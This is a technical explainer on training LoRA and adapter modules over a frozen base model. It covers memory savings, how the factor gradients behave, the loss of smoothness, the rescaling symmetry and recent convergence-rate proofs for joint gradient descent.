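# Training a small module on a frozen base model: how adapters and low-rank updates are optimised, and what is proved about their convergence and generalisation

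## What is frozen, what is trained and what a block is

A base model is a large neural network that a developer has pretrained on a very large and general body of data. Leading language models now have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments), according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning adapts the base model to a new task, such as following instructions or writing database queries, by continuing the training on a much smaller body of data chosen for that task. Full fine-tuning lets every weight of the base model change. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods freeze those weights and train only a small set of added parameters, called the module. By far the most common module is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices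 to a weight matrix.

*Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for such methods, writes the division as a formula. Let Θ stand for the pretrained parameters, Φ for the module's parameters, D for the data and ℓ for the loss. Training then looks for

Φ* = argmin over Φ of ℓ(D; Θ, Φ).

The frozen base's weights Θ appear in the loss, but training does not minimise over them. They take part in every computation and affect every gradient that reaches the module, but they stay constant during optimisation, as the data do. Ordinary LoRA therefore does not train the module jointly with the base.

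### Why people freeze the base

The main reason to freeze the base model is to save memory. Using a weight requires storing little besides the weight itself, but training it also requires storing its gradient and the optimiser's records. Adam, the usual optimiser for these models, keeps two running averages for every number it trains, often at higher precision than the weight. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, give a rule of thumb of 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters for full fine-tuning, or about 128 GB for a model with 8 billion. Frozen weights need no stored gradients or optimiser records. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *LoRA*, cut the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about what the weights alone take up.

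Freezing saves less arithmetic than memory. For an N by N weight matrix, the forward pass takes N² multiply-adds per token. The backward pass takes another N² to compute the gradient passed to earlier layers, and a further N² to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. Freezing the matrix removes only this last N², because modules in earlier layers still need the gradient that passes through the frozen weights. A LoRA module of rank r adds 6Nr multiply-adds. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that the total is slightly more than two thirds of what full fine-tuning needs. In practice the gain can be smaller. Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA on GPT-3 and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, an increase of about a third, whereas the operation count alone would allow about 50%.

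Small modules also save storage. Each fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 GB. Hu and colleagues trained a 35 MB module for it, so a hundred adapted versions fit in about 354 GB instead of 35 TB. Their module was unusually small for LoRA. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) assumes modules of around 1% of the model's size, which in its example comes to 2 GB each and 1 TB for five hundred.

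With a shared base, a serving engine can also hold one copy of the base in GPU memory and process many users' requests in one batch, with a separate module for each user (Tran and Yu, 2026, *EpiLoRA*). If the engine instead merged each module into the base weights, it would have one full model per module and could no longer batch the users together. When the base is stored in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, merging also rounds the result, and any change smaller than half a rounding step is lost. However, keeping the modules separate increases latency. On an 8-billion-parameter model, one module of rank 64 raised the latency of a single request by 16% with a 16-bit base and by 43% with a 4-bit base, before the improvements that Tran and Yu propose.

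These are all engineering reasons. Thinking Machines Lab thinks such advantages are enough to explain LoRA's popularity, and treats whether LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning as a separate question.

### The two main modules

The older design is the adapter, a small two-layer network that Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted into the language model BERT. If h is the vector that a part of the base model puts out, the adapter replaces it with

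h + U·σ(D·h).

The matrix D compresses the d numbers in h to m numbers, where m is smaller than d, σ is a nonlinear function applied to each, and U expands the result back to d numbers. Including the bias terms, which the formula omits, an adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in each layer of BERT, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Both matrices start near zero, so the adapter initially passes h on almost unchanged, and they observed that training could fail if the adapter started too far from this behaviour. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, their adapters scored 80.0 on average against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with trained parameters equal to 3.6% of the model for each task.

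LoRA leaves the layers as they are and changes the weight matrix. In place of the pretrained matrix W0, with d rows and k columns, the layer uses

W0 + sBA,

where A is r by k, B is d by r, and s is a fixed scaling number that Hu and colleagues set to α/r for a constant α. A and B are the factors. A acts on the layer's input and starts at random values, while B produces the output side of the update and starts at zero. The product is then zero too, and training begins exactly at the base model. The rank r, the inner dimension of the product, limits how many independent directions the update can use.

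Because there is no nonlinear function between A and B, anyone who needs only one version of the model can compute W0 + sBA once and run the result with no extra computation. An adapter does not allow this, because of σ, and its two layers must run in sequence with the rest of the model. Hu and colleagues timed adapters in GPT-2 medium, a small predecessor of GPT-3, and found that they slowed processing by 21% to 30% for a single short input, but by only 2% to 3% for large batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) now lists LoRA as the standard method and adapters as rarely used. (Papers on LoRA often call its matrices adapters as well, but the name was first used for the bottleneck network.) Prompt and prefix tuning instead train a few vectors that act like additional input tokens, which, as Li and colleagues point out, gives the model a longer context to process.

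For a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, a common size, LoRA with rank 8 trains two matrices, A and B, with 8 × 4096 = 32,768 parameters each. The total is 65,536, or 0.39% of the 16,777,216 parameters in the full matrix. In general, LoRA trains r(d + k) parameters instead of dk. This count grows in proportion to the rank, so at rank 128 LoRA would train 6.25% as many parameters as the full matrix has. An adapter with a bottleneck of 8 on vectors of length 4096 has 69,640 parameters, nearly the same as the rank-8 LoRA module.

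Published figures for the size of a module vary considerably. Tran and Yu give a fraction of a percent of the model, while Li and colleagues give 1% to 2%. The size depends heavily on the rank and on how many of the matrices receive a module. For rank-256 modules on all the weight matrices of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion trained parameters, almost 9% of the model.

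### Blocks and the order of updates

A block is a group of parameters that an optimiser treats as one unit. In a LoRA module, the blocks are the two factors, A and B. Modules in different layers are also separate blocks. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and Hu and colleagues usually adapted two matrices in each, which makes 192 modules and 384 factors. Some set-ups add a new output layer. Houlsby and colleagues did this for classification, and also retrained the layer-normalisation parameters. A few set-ups train the base itself, which changes the problem. When researchers ask whether joint training works for LoRA, they mean training these blocks together, most often A and B.

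A joint update changes all blocks at once, using gradients taken at the same point. Write ℓ(A, B) for the loss as a function of the factors, η for the learning rate (the length of the step relative to the gradient) and t for the step number. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, study this form, which is also the usual practice:

A(t+1) = A(t) − η ∇_A ℓ(A(t), B(t))
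B(t+1) = B(t) − η ∇_B ℓ(A(t), B(t)).

An alternating update changes one block and then computes the next block's gradient at the new point. If A goes first, the line for A stays the same and the line for B becomes

B(t+1) = B(t) − η ∇_B ℓ(A(t+1), B(t)).

In a toy problem that Li and colleagues also use, both factors are single numbers, a and b, and the loss is ½(ba − 1)². Starting from a = 1 and b = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.5, one joint update gives a = 1.125 and b = 0.75. The alternating update gives the same a, but it computes the update to b after the change in a has reduced the error, so b moves only to about 0.746. The two methods barely differ after one step here, but in a large model each round of alternating updates requires two backward passes through the network, while the joint update requires one. Li and colleagues give this as the reason why alternating schemes are not yet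 widely used for LoRA.

How the parameters are divided into blocks makes no difference by itself. Mu and Klabjan stack B and the transpose of A into a single matrix V and show that joint gradient descent with one learning rate is the same as gradient descent on V. For several layers, they combine the modules into one larger pair of factors and use a loss that depends only on the parts of the product that correspond to actual layers. The division matters when the blocks have different learning rates, when one of them stays fixed, or when they are updated in turn.

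### Smoothness and the fixed learning rate

Most proofs about gradient descent start from an assumption called smoothness, which says that the gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, with one constant for the whole space. For a loss ℓ(W) this means that some number L satisfies

‖∇ℓ(W) − ∇ℓ(W′)‖ ≤ L‖W − W′‖ for all W and W′.

The assumption matters because a gradient describes the slope only at the point where the optimiser computes it. A step of some length relies on the slope staying roughly the same along the way, and smoothness limits how wrong that can be. For one step of gradient descent it implies

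ℓ(W − η∇ℓ(W)) ≤ ℓ(W) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇ℓ(W)‖².

As long as η is below 2/L, the bracket is positive and the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. Since L is the same everywhere, a learning rate chosen below this limit before training stays below it throughout, which is the usual justification for a fixed rate.

A convergence rate also follows. With η = 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ(W)‖²/(2L). The total decrease cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, so over T steps the smallest squared gradient norm is at most 2L/T times that gap. Mu and Klabjan use this 1/T rate as the standard for judging LoRA.

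The result guarantees only a small gradient. A point where the gradient is zero is called a stationary point. It may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A minimum may be only local, meaning that the loss there is no higher than at nearby points, whereas at a global minimum the loss is no higher than at any other point. Mu and Klabjan note that LoRA has a stationary point where both factors are zero, whatever the loss. This is one reason to start only B at zero.

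In practice nobody knows L for a large language model, and people find a learning rate by trying several, as Thinking Machines Lab did for every configuration in their experiments. Smoothness still guarantees that a safe fixed rate exists. LoRA loses this guarantee in general, because a loss that is smooth in the full weight need not be smooth in the factors.

### Representation, training and new data

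A module may do worse than full fine-tuning because it can't represent a good enough solution, because training doesn't find one, or because the solution it finds doesn't carry over to new data. Textbooks treat these problems separately. In the lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, Weissmann (2026) calls them approximation, training and generalisation, and covers only training.

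Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, attach a quantity to each. Consider all the networks that one can reach by setting the module's parameters. The approximation error is the expected loss on new data of the best network among them, minus that of the best predictor of any kind. The optimisation error is the training loss of the network that the algorithm returns, minus the lowest training loss that any network in the set achieves. The statistical error is the largest difference, over the whole set, between a network's loss on the training data and its expected loss on new data. For the one network that training returns, the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data is the generalisation gap. On average, the returned network's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most

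approximation error + optimisation error + 2 × statistical error.

Full fine-tuning can reach every network that LoRA can, and more, so LoRA's approximation error is at least as large as that of full fine-tuning. Its statistical error is at most as large, because it is a maximum over fewer networks. The size of either difference remains open, and a maximum over a whole set may be a poor guide to the single network that training returns. The optimisation error has no such ordering, since it depends on the algorithm and on the shape of the loss in the parameters being trained. If a LoRA run ends with a higher training loss than full fine-tuning, its rank may be too low for the task, or it may have stopped short of what its rank allows. These two explanations cannot be distinguished by the training loss.

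## How writing the update as a product changes the optimisation problem

The loss of a LoRA module depends on A and B only through their product, but gradient descent changes A and B separately. Each step therefore depends on how the product is split into factors, and the loss no longer has a single smoothness constant that would justify a fixed learning rate.

### The factor gradients and the joint step

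Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted weight W0 + sBA. It is a d by k matrix, like the weight itself. Take s = 1 for now. A small change dB in B changes the weight by dB·A, and so changes the loss by ⟨G, dB·A⟩, where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is the same number as ⟨G·Aᵀ, dB⟩, so the gradient for B is G·Aᵀ. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, derive both gradients in this way:

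∇_B ℓ = G·Aᵀ and ∇_A ℓ = Bᵀ·G.

Each factor determines which parts of G affect the other factor's gradient. The gradient for B depends only on the part of G that lies in the input directions spanned by the r rows of A, and the gradient for A depends only on the part that lies in the output directions spanned by the columns of B.

A joint update puts both gradients into the product at once. Multiplying out gives the change in the weight:

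(B − ηGAᵀ)(A − ηBᵀG) − BA = −η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA) + η²·G(BA)ᵀG.

For a general s, the term in η is multiplied by s² and the term in η² by s³. Full fine-tuning would change the weight by −ηG. *LoRA-Pro* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a LoRA step as a full fine-tuning step with G replaced by a matrix of rank at most 2r. A single step can have rank 2r even though the whole update BA never exceeds rank r, because a step can change both the directions that BA uses and its size along them.

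The term in η always points downhill, since its inner product with G is −η(‖BᵀG‖² + ‖GAᵀ‖²). The inner product of the η² term with G can have either sign. *LoRA Done RITE* (Yen, Si and colleagues, 2024) calls the η² term typically negligible because it depends on the square of the learning rate. Even without that term, the update is not an ordinary gradient step, because BBᵀ and AᵀA multiply the gradient and change as the factors change.

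### The first step uses a random slice of the gradient

At the start B is zero, so the gradient for A is zero too and only B moves. The change in the weight is then exactly

−ηs²·G·A₀ᵀA₀,

where A₀ is the random starting value of A. The matrix A₀ᵀA₀ has rank r, and the training data have no influence on it. With the usual Gaussian start, its r directions form a uniformly random subspace. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) shows that the filtered gradient almost surely has rank r, provided that G has at least that rank. The module therefore uses its full rank from the first step, but on a small part of G.

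*Bernoulli-LoRA* (Sokolov, Sadiev and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a projection onto r random directions out of n equals, on average, r/n times the identity. If the rows of A₀ are orthonormal, the first step therefore keeps on average r/k of the squared size of G, which is 0.2% for rank 8 and 4096 inputs. A higher learning rate can make up for the shorter step but can't restore the directions that the projection removed.

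The first step distorts G only on the input side. Suppose that G has rank one, G = uvᵀ, so that reducing the loss requires changing the output along u when the input points along v. The first step then has the form u(A₀ᵀA₀v)ᵀ, which keeps the output direction u exactly but replaces v with its random projection A₀ᵀA₀v.

A starts to move at the second step. By then B is of order η, so under gradient descent A moves by order η², which changes the weight only at order η³. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) gives the same order for the error of treating A as frozen. *LoRA-GA²* (He and Fan, 2026) approximates the whole update over T steps by −ηs² times the sum of the gradients, each multiplied by A₀ᵀA₀. This approximation needs small steps and is less suited to Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent size, so that from the second step on A moves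 at a rate comparable to B's, however small A's gradient is.

### A model with one number in each factor

The toy problem from the comparison of joint and alternating updates shows the rest. Its loss is

J(b, a) = ½(ba − t)², with t = 1.

The loss, written in terms of the product w = ba, is ½(w − 1)². Its curvature is 1 everywhere, so gradient descent on w is stable for any learning rate below 2.

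In terms of the factors, the minima form a curve, since every pair with ba = 1 has zero loss. The second derivatives are a² for b, b² for a, and 2ba − t for the mixed term, which equals t at a minimum. The matrix of second derivatives there has eigenvalue 0 in the direction along the curve and a² + b² in the perpendicular direction, so the largest curvature is a² + b². *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (Moon, 2026) gives the matching condition for stability, a² + b² ≤ 2/η.

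The minima (b, a) = (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) have the same product, so they represent the same model. At (1, 1), the largest curvature is 2 and the largest stable learning rate is 1. At (0.1, 10), the largest curvature is 100.01 and the learning rate must stay below about 0.02.

The difference shows within a few steps when training starts close to each minimum, with a product of 1.01 and a learning rate of 0.5. One joint update from (1, 1.01) brings the product to 0.99992, which reduces the error by a factor of more than 100. Successive updates from (0.101, 10) take the product to 0.51, then 25, then about 2,400. In both cases, one step of gradient descent directly on w would move it from 1.01 to 1.005.

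The limit 2/η is local, and exceeding it does not always end in divergence. Moon restates a result of Liang and Montúfar, which holds for learning rates below 1/t and for almost every starting point. Define

Q = a² + b² + √((a² + b²)² − 16t(ba − t)).

Gradient descent converges to a minimum if Q < 8/η and diverges if Q > 8/η. At a minimum, Q = 2(a² + b²), so the boundary is a² + b² = 4/η, twice the stability limit. When a² + b² at a sharp minimum is between 2/η and 4/η, gradient descent leaves that minimum and settles at a flatter one. For the minimum at (0.1, 10), this happens at learning rates between about 0.02 and 0.04. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves convergence of this kind for a wider class of losses of the form l(ba), including binary cross-entropy, when the starting curvature is only slightly above 2/η.

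### Why no single smoothness constant exists

The largest curvature, a² + b², grows without bound along the curve ba = 1. A smoothness constant L must be at least as large as the curvature at every point, so the loss has no such constant as a function of a and b, even though it is smooth in w.

Sun and colleagues prove the same for matrices with an equally small example. They take the loss ½‖W‖² with W0 = 0 and set both factors to n times the identity. The distance from the origin grows in proportion to n, but the gradient grows with n³, so no constant can bound their ratio. For a general loss, the curvature along a change (dB, dA) of the factors is

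⟨dW, H[dW]⟩ + 2s⟨G, dB·dA⟩, with dW = s(dB·A + B·dA),

where H stands for the second derivatives of the loss in the full weight. Smoothness in the full weight limits H, but dW grows with the factors, and G can grow as well. Large factors and large gradients therefore both call for smaller steps.

Malinovsky, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Asymmetric Chain of LoRA*, tested LoRA on a quadratic problem with 3 by 3 matrices. At the textbook learning rate of 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant of the original loss, LoRA could diverge. At smaller rates it converged, but to a stationary point far from the best solution.

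This problem arises from training both factors with no limit on their size, and it does not rule out convergence. If the factors stay within a bounded region, a smoothness constant exists for that region. Some proofs don't require such a constant because they shrink the learning rate as the factors grow. The loss is also smooth in B alone when A is fixed.

### The rescaling symmetry

The two minima (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) are one case of a general symmetry. For any nonzero number c, the pair (B/c, cA) has the same product as (B, A), and therefore the same loss on every input. The gradients do change. The gradient for B becomes c times as large and the gradient for A becomes c times smaller, so the part of the joint step in η turns into

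−η(BBᵀG/c² + c²·GAᵀA).

Two copies of the same model therefore take different steps. At c = 10, the ratio between the two contributions changes by a factor of 10,000. Only the η² term stays the same, because it depends on the factors only through BA. Yen and colleagues show that Adam does not solve the problem. Adam cancels the change in gradient size, so each factor moves by the same amount as before, but this movement is multiplied by the other factor, which is now c times larger or smaller. The ratio still changes by a factor of c², which is 100 when c = 10.

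*LoRA-Muon* (2026) states the full symmetry, which is larger: the pair (BR⁻¹, RA) has the same product as (B, A) for any invertible r by r matrix R. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent treats such pairs alike only when R is a rotation or reflection, and Adam only when R reorders the r directions or flips their signs. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports an experiment on attention heads, where the query and key matrices also enter as a product. Two copies of a network started from equivalent weights and received the same data in the same order, but under Adam they computed different functions after the first step. Some optimisers remove this dependence on the choice of factors by rescaling the gradients with matrices computed from the factors.

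The symmetry also determines which of the many equivalent minima training reaches. In the limit of very small steps with equal learning rates, the matrix BᵀB − AAᵀ stays constant, as Li, Yang and colleagues derive from earlier work on factorised networks. In the one-number model this is b² − a². Combined with ba = 1 at the end of training, it fixes the final curvature:

a² + b² = √((a₀² − b₀²)² + 4).

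A LoRA-like start has b₀ = 0. With a₀ = 1, training with small steps ends at a minimum with curvature 2.24. With a₀ = 10, it ends very close to (0.1, 10), where the curvature is 100. The random initial size of A therefore affects the curvature of the final minimum, which determines the largest learning rate that is stable there.

Finite steps weaken this link. Each joint update of the model's factors multiplies b² − a² by 1 − η²(ba − 1)², so larger steps and larger errors bring the factors closer to balance. The effect is often small, and a very unbalanced start limits how large the learning rate can be. In *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021), gradient descent on the same loss, starting from factors of 20 and 0.07, converged with a learning rate of about 0.0099 and diverged at a slightly higher one.

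### The stationary point at the origin

LoRA always has a stationary point where both factors are zero, because the factor gradients G·Aᵀ and Bᵀ·G each contain a factor and so vanish there whatever G is. The product form therefore adds a stationary point at the base model, where full fine-tuning would normally have a nonzero gradient. Mu and Klabjan point out that LoRA could in principle converge there even if the best solution is far away.

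In the one-number model, the second derivatives at the origin are 0 for each factor and −1 for the mixed term. The Hessian therefore has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle. Along b = a the loss is ½(a² − 1)², which falls at first, while along b = −a it is ½(a² + 1)², which rises. Moon notes that the only other stationary points are the minima.

The same argument works for any loss whose gradient at the base model is nonzero. Near the origin, the loss changes by s⟨G, dB·dA⟩ to leading order. Some choice of dB and dA makes this negative, and reversing the sign of dB makes it positive. The origin can therefore be a minimum only if G is zero, in which case full fine-tuning would not change the weights either. With matrices, however, the factorisation can also add stationary points away from the origin. The gradients with respect to B and A both vanish when G is nonzero but its columns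 are orthogonal to the columns of B and its rows are orthogonal to the rows of A.

A saddle can still slow training. LoRA starts away from the origin because A₀ is not zero, but if A₀ is small, the gradient for B is also small. In the model, with b = 0, a = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the sum a + b grows by about 10% per step and needs roughly 50 steps to become a hundred times larger. Mu and Klabjan found small gradients at the start when they trained ResNet-18, an image network, and concluded that training began in a flat region near the origin. The size of A₀ is therefore a compromise, since a small A₀ starts training close to the saddle and a large one leads to sharp minima.

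### What carries over to bottleneck adapters

For an adapter, which adds U·σ(D·h) to h, write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's output. For one token, the gradients for the two matrices are

∇_U ℓ = g·σ(Dh)ᵀ and ∇_D ℓ = (σ′(Dh) ⊙ Uᵀg)·hᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The coupling is the same as in LoRA. D determines what reaches U through σ(Dh), and U filters the gradient for D.

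The rescaling symmetry partly survives. If σ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, then σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every positive c. The pair (U/c, cD) then computes the same function as (U, D), provided that any bias inside σ is also multiplied by c. A negative c does not work, and with a nonlinearity such as tanh even positive rescaling changes the function. Each of the m bottleneck units can have its own positive constant, but the units can't mix freely as LoRA's r directions can. The consequence for curvature is still the same. Gan cites an observation by Dinh and colleagues that any network with this scaling property has arbitrarily sharp minima.

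Setting U and D to zero also makes both their gradients zero if σ(0) = 0 and there is no bias inside σ. If the adapter has a trained output bias, that bias has gradient g, which is usually not zero, so the adapter as a whole is not at a stationary point. The zero gradients of U and D matter more for adapters than for LoRA, because Houlsby and colleagues start both matrices near zero.

Theorems about LoRA do not carry over so easily. Without σ, an adapter would compute (I + UD)h, a low-rank update of the identity matrix. With σ, no fixed change to a weight matrix reproduces the adapter for all inputs, and Li, Yang and colleagues accordingly classify adapters as extensions of the network. Several convergence results depend on the missing product:

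- Mu and Klabjan's rate for joint gradient descent relies on BA being one block of the matrix VVᵀ, where V stacks B and Aᵀ.
- Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails Loudly*, argue from the rank and singular values of the product.
- Malinovsky and colleagues and Sokolov and colleagues train one factor against a fixed random one, so that each step multiplies G by a fixed matrix.
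- *AltLoRA* (2025), which updates the factors in turn, uses the fact that equivalent pairs share the column space of B and the row space of A.

For adapters, the nearest equivalent is to fix D and train only U. The output is then linear in U, and a loss that is smooth in the adapter's output is also smooth in U as long as the values σ(Dh) stay bounded. Fixing U and training D does not simplify the problem in this way, because D is inside σ.

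## The case for training both factors together

Updating A and B together is the original way to train LoRA and still the usual one. A single backward pass gives the gradients for both factors. To first order, the joint update lowers the loss by η(‖GAᵀ‖² + ‖BᵀG‖²), whereas training B alone would lower it by only the first term, for almost the same computation.

Joint training also lets both sides of the update adapt to the data. If A stays at its random start A₀, the rows of every update that training can reach lie in the span of A₀'s r rows. When A is trained too, each gradient step changes it by −ηBᵀG, whose rows are combinations of the rows of G. Input directions that matter for the loss can therefore enter A, and even a rank-1 module can represent any rank-one change exactly.

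Joint training used to have weak theoretical support. Malinovsky and colleagues doubted LoRA's convergence guarantees because smoothness is lost when both factors are trained together. Two papers from 2026 prove that joint gradient descent converges if the learning rate shrinks as the factors grow, assuming only that the original loss is smooth and bounded below.

### Earlier proofs assumed bounded factors

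Earlier proofs obtained the missing smoothness constant by assuming that the factors stay in a bounded region. As examples, Mu and Klabjan cite *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), which studies training shared across many devices and assumes fixed limits on the norms of A and B, and a 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which assumes a limit on the singular values of both factors. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026), which describes LoRA training in the limit of very small steps, still assumes that the factors stay uniformly bounded.

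Such an assumption concerns the path training will take, so nobody can check it beforehand. The assumed bound also appears as a constant in the final rate, so a loose bound gives a poor rate. Mu and Klabjan object that the assumption reduces the problem to ordinary gradient descent and removes what is specific to LoRA.

### From two factors to one matrix

Mu and Klabjan assume that the loss is L-smooth in the full weight, with L ≥ 1, and bounded below by ℓ*. We again set s = 1, since any other scaling only replaces L by s²L. They stack B on top of Aᵀ to form a matrix V and write the loss as a function J(V), so joint gradient descent on the factors is gradient descent on J. The squared norm ‖V‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² measures the combined size of the factors.

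For a loss that is smooth in V, a change D would raise J above its linear prediction by at most a constant times ‖D‖². Mu and Klabjan prove a longer inequality:

J(V + D) ≤ J(V) + ⟨∇J(V), D⟩ + (√2·L‖V‖² + ‖G‖)·‖D‖² + √2·L‖V‖·‖D‖³ + (√2/4)·L‖D‖⁴.

The coefficient of ‖D‖² acts as the smoothness constant, but it grows with the factors and the gradient G. The cubic and quartic terms appear because the product changes by dB·A + B·dA + dB·dA, and the last term is second-order.

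The inequality shows how short a step must be. Mu and Klabjan choose

η_t = min{ 1 / (4√2·L(‖V_t‖² + ‖G_t‖)), 1 }.

With this learning rate, each of the three extra terms is at most a quarter of η_t‖∇J(V_t)‖². The step therefore lowers the loss by at least the remaining quarter, (η_t/4)‖∇J(V_t)‖².

In the model with one number in each factor, G is zero and L is 1 at every minimum, so the rule gives a learning rate of 1/(4√2(a² + b²)). The largest stable learning rate is 2/(a² + b²), so the rule is about 11 times stricter than necessary. It still scales correctly with the size of the factors, giving 0.088 at (1, 1) and 0.0018 at (0.1, 10).

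### From the size of the factors to a rate

Let Δ be the starting loss minus ℓ*. As for a smooth loss, adding up the decreases over T steps gives

Σ η_t‖∇J(V_t)‖² ≤ 4Δ.

The smallest squared gradient norm during the run is therefore at most 4Δ divided by the sum of the learning rates. If the learning rates shrank so fast that their sum stayed finite, this bound would not prove convergence, because training could stall where the gradient is not zero.

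The term ‖G_t‖ in the learning rate causes no difficulty. For a smooth loss, ‖G‖² is at most 2L times the distance of the loss from its lower bound, and the loss only falls. What remains is ‖V_t‖². One step changes it according to

‖V_{t+1}‖² ≤ ‖V_t‖² + 2η_t‖V_t‖·‖∇J(V_t)‖ + η_t²‖∇J(V_t)‖².

Mu and Klabjan replace 2‖V_t‖·‖∇J(V_t)‖ by the larger quantity ‖V_t‖² + ‖∇J(V_t)‖². The rule for η_t keeps η_t‖V_t‖² below 1/(4√2·L), so each step adds at most this constant, plus gradient terms whose total over the whole run is at most 8Δ. Hence

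‖V_T‖² ≤ ‖V₀‖² + T/(4√2·L) + 8Δ.

The squared norm grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, so the learning rate falls no faster than 1/t. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T grows like log T, the sum of the learning rates over T steps grows at least that fast, and the smallest squared gradient norm is O(1/log T). If the factors stay bounded, the learning rate stays above a positive constant, its sum grows at least in proportion to T, and the bound improves to O(1/T), as for a smooth loss.

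A logarithmic rate is extremely slow. Halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Still, it was the first rate for ordinary joint descent on a general smooth loss with no assumption about the factors. The rank affects the rate only through the starting norm ‖V₀‖. The proof extends to several modules if the loss is smooth in all the adapted weight matrices together, and the smoothness constant then at most doubles.

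That last condition is restrictive. If training changes two successive linear layers with one weight each, w₁ and w₂, a squared loss such as ½(w₂w₁ − 1)² has the same form as the toy problem and has no smoothness constant. The assumption fits a single trained layer well, which is why Mu and Klabjan begin their experiments with logistic regression, but it is an idealisation for modules in many layers of a deep network.

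### What the factor norms did in practice

The experiments compare constant learning rates with rules modelled on the theorem. One rule is c/(‖V‖² + ‖G‖) with a tuned constant c. LoRA does not normally compute G, so a second rule replaces ‖G‖ with the square root of the loss, and a third divides c by the square root of the factor gradient's norm. All runs use mini-batches, although the theorem covers only exact gradients.

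For the logistic regression, a pretrained ResNet-18 turned CIFAR-10 images into vectors of 512 numbers, and Mu and Klabjan trained a rank-4 module on the classifier. High constant learning rates were unstable and low ones slow, while the adaptive rules were faster and steadier. The norm ‖V‖ rose throughout the 60 epochs and was still growing when the runs were extended to 1,000, although the loss had seemed to level off early. Mu and Klabjan interpret this as convergence towards a stationary point at infinity. That is possible with the cross-entropy loss they used, because a classifier that already gets every training example right can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights. No finite run can show that the growth never stops, but this result is a reason not to simply assume a fixed bound on the factors.

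By contrast, when Mu and Klabjan trained a ResNet-18 directly on CIFAR-10 with rank-20 modules, ‖V‖ eventually stopped growing. So both cases of the theorem seem to occur. Neither image experiment is fine-tuning in the usual sense, because the modules were added to frozen random weights. In both experiments, LoRA converged more slowly than training the full weights.

They then fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the instruction dataset Alpaca with rank 32. When the entries of A had an initial standard deviation of 0.001, the adaptive rules again did better than constant learning rates. With a standard deviation of 1/32, most of the advantage disappeared, because ‖V‖ started so large and grew so little relative to its initial size that the adaptive learning rate was nearly constant. Mu and Klabjan point out that such a run can appear to converge at a rate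 of O(1/T) throughout the period observed. For language models with a large initial A, the slowdown in their theorem may therefore have no visible effect.

### A polynomial rate for the same algorithm

*On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and Lui, 2026) keeps the algorithm and its learning rate and improves only the estimate of the norm. Mu and Klabjan bound the middle term, 2η_t‖V_t‖·‖∇J(V_t)‖, separately at each step, which allows for a large gradient every time. The sum of η_t‖∇J(V_t)‖² over the whole run is at most 4Δ, however, so large gradients must be rare or the learning rate small.

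To use this, Wang and colleagues split η_t into √η_t·√η_t. The learning-rate rule keeps √η_t‖V_t‖ below a constant, which leaves a constant times √η_t‖∇J(V_t)‖. They add these terms up before estimating them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of t such numbers is at most √t times the square root of the sum of their squares, and that second sum is at most 4Δ. The result is

‖V_t‖² ≤ ‖V₀‖² + 4Δ + 4√(Δt/(4√2·L)).

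The squared norm grows at most like √t, so the learning rate falls no faster than 1/√t and its sum over T steps grows at least like √T. The smallest squared gradient norm over those steps is therefore O(1/√T).

Mu and Klabjan's rate guarantees a gradient norm of at most ε after exp(O(ε⁻²)) steps, and the new rate guarantees it after O(ε⁻⁴). At ε = 0.1, with every hidden constant equal to 1, that is e¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) steps compared with 10,000. If the factors stay bounded, 100 steps are enough.

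The real constants are much larger than 1. Wang and colleagues give theirs explicitly, and for Δ = L = ‖V₀‖ = 1 it is about 35,000, which makes 350 million steps at ε = 0.1. The bound is therefore useless for predicting training time, but it now grows more slowly as ε shrinks. Halving ε multiplies the number of steps by 16 instead of raising it to the fourth power. Neither paper shows that any run needs this many steps, so the remaining gap to the ε⁻² of smooth losses could come from the proof and not from LoRA.

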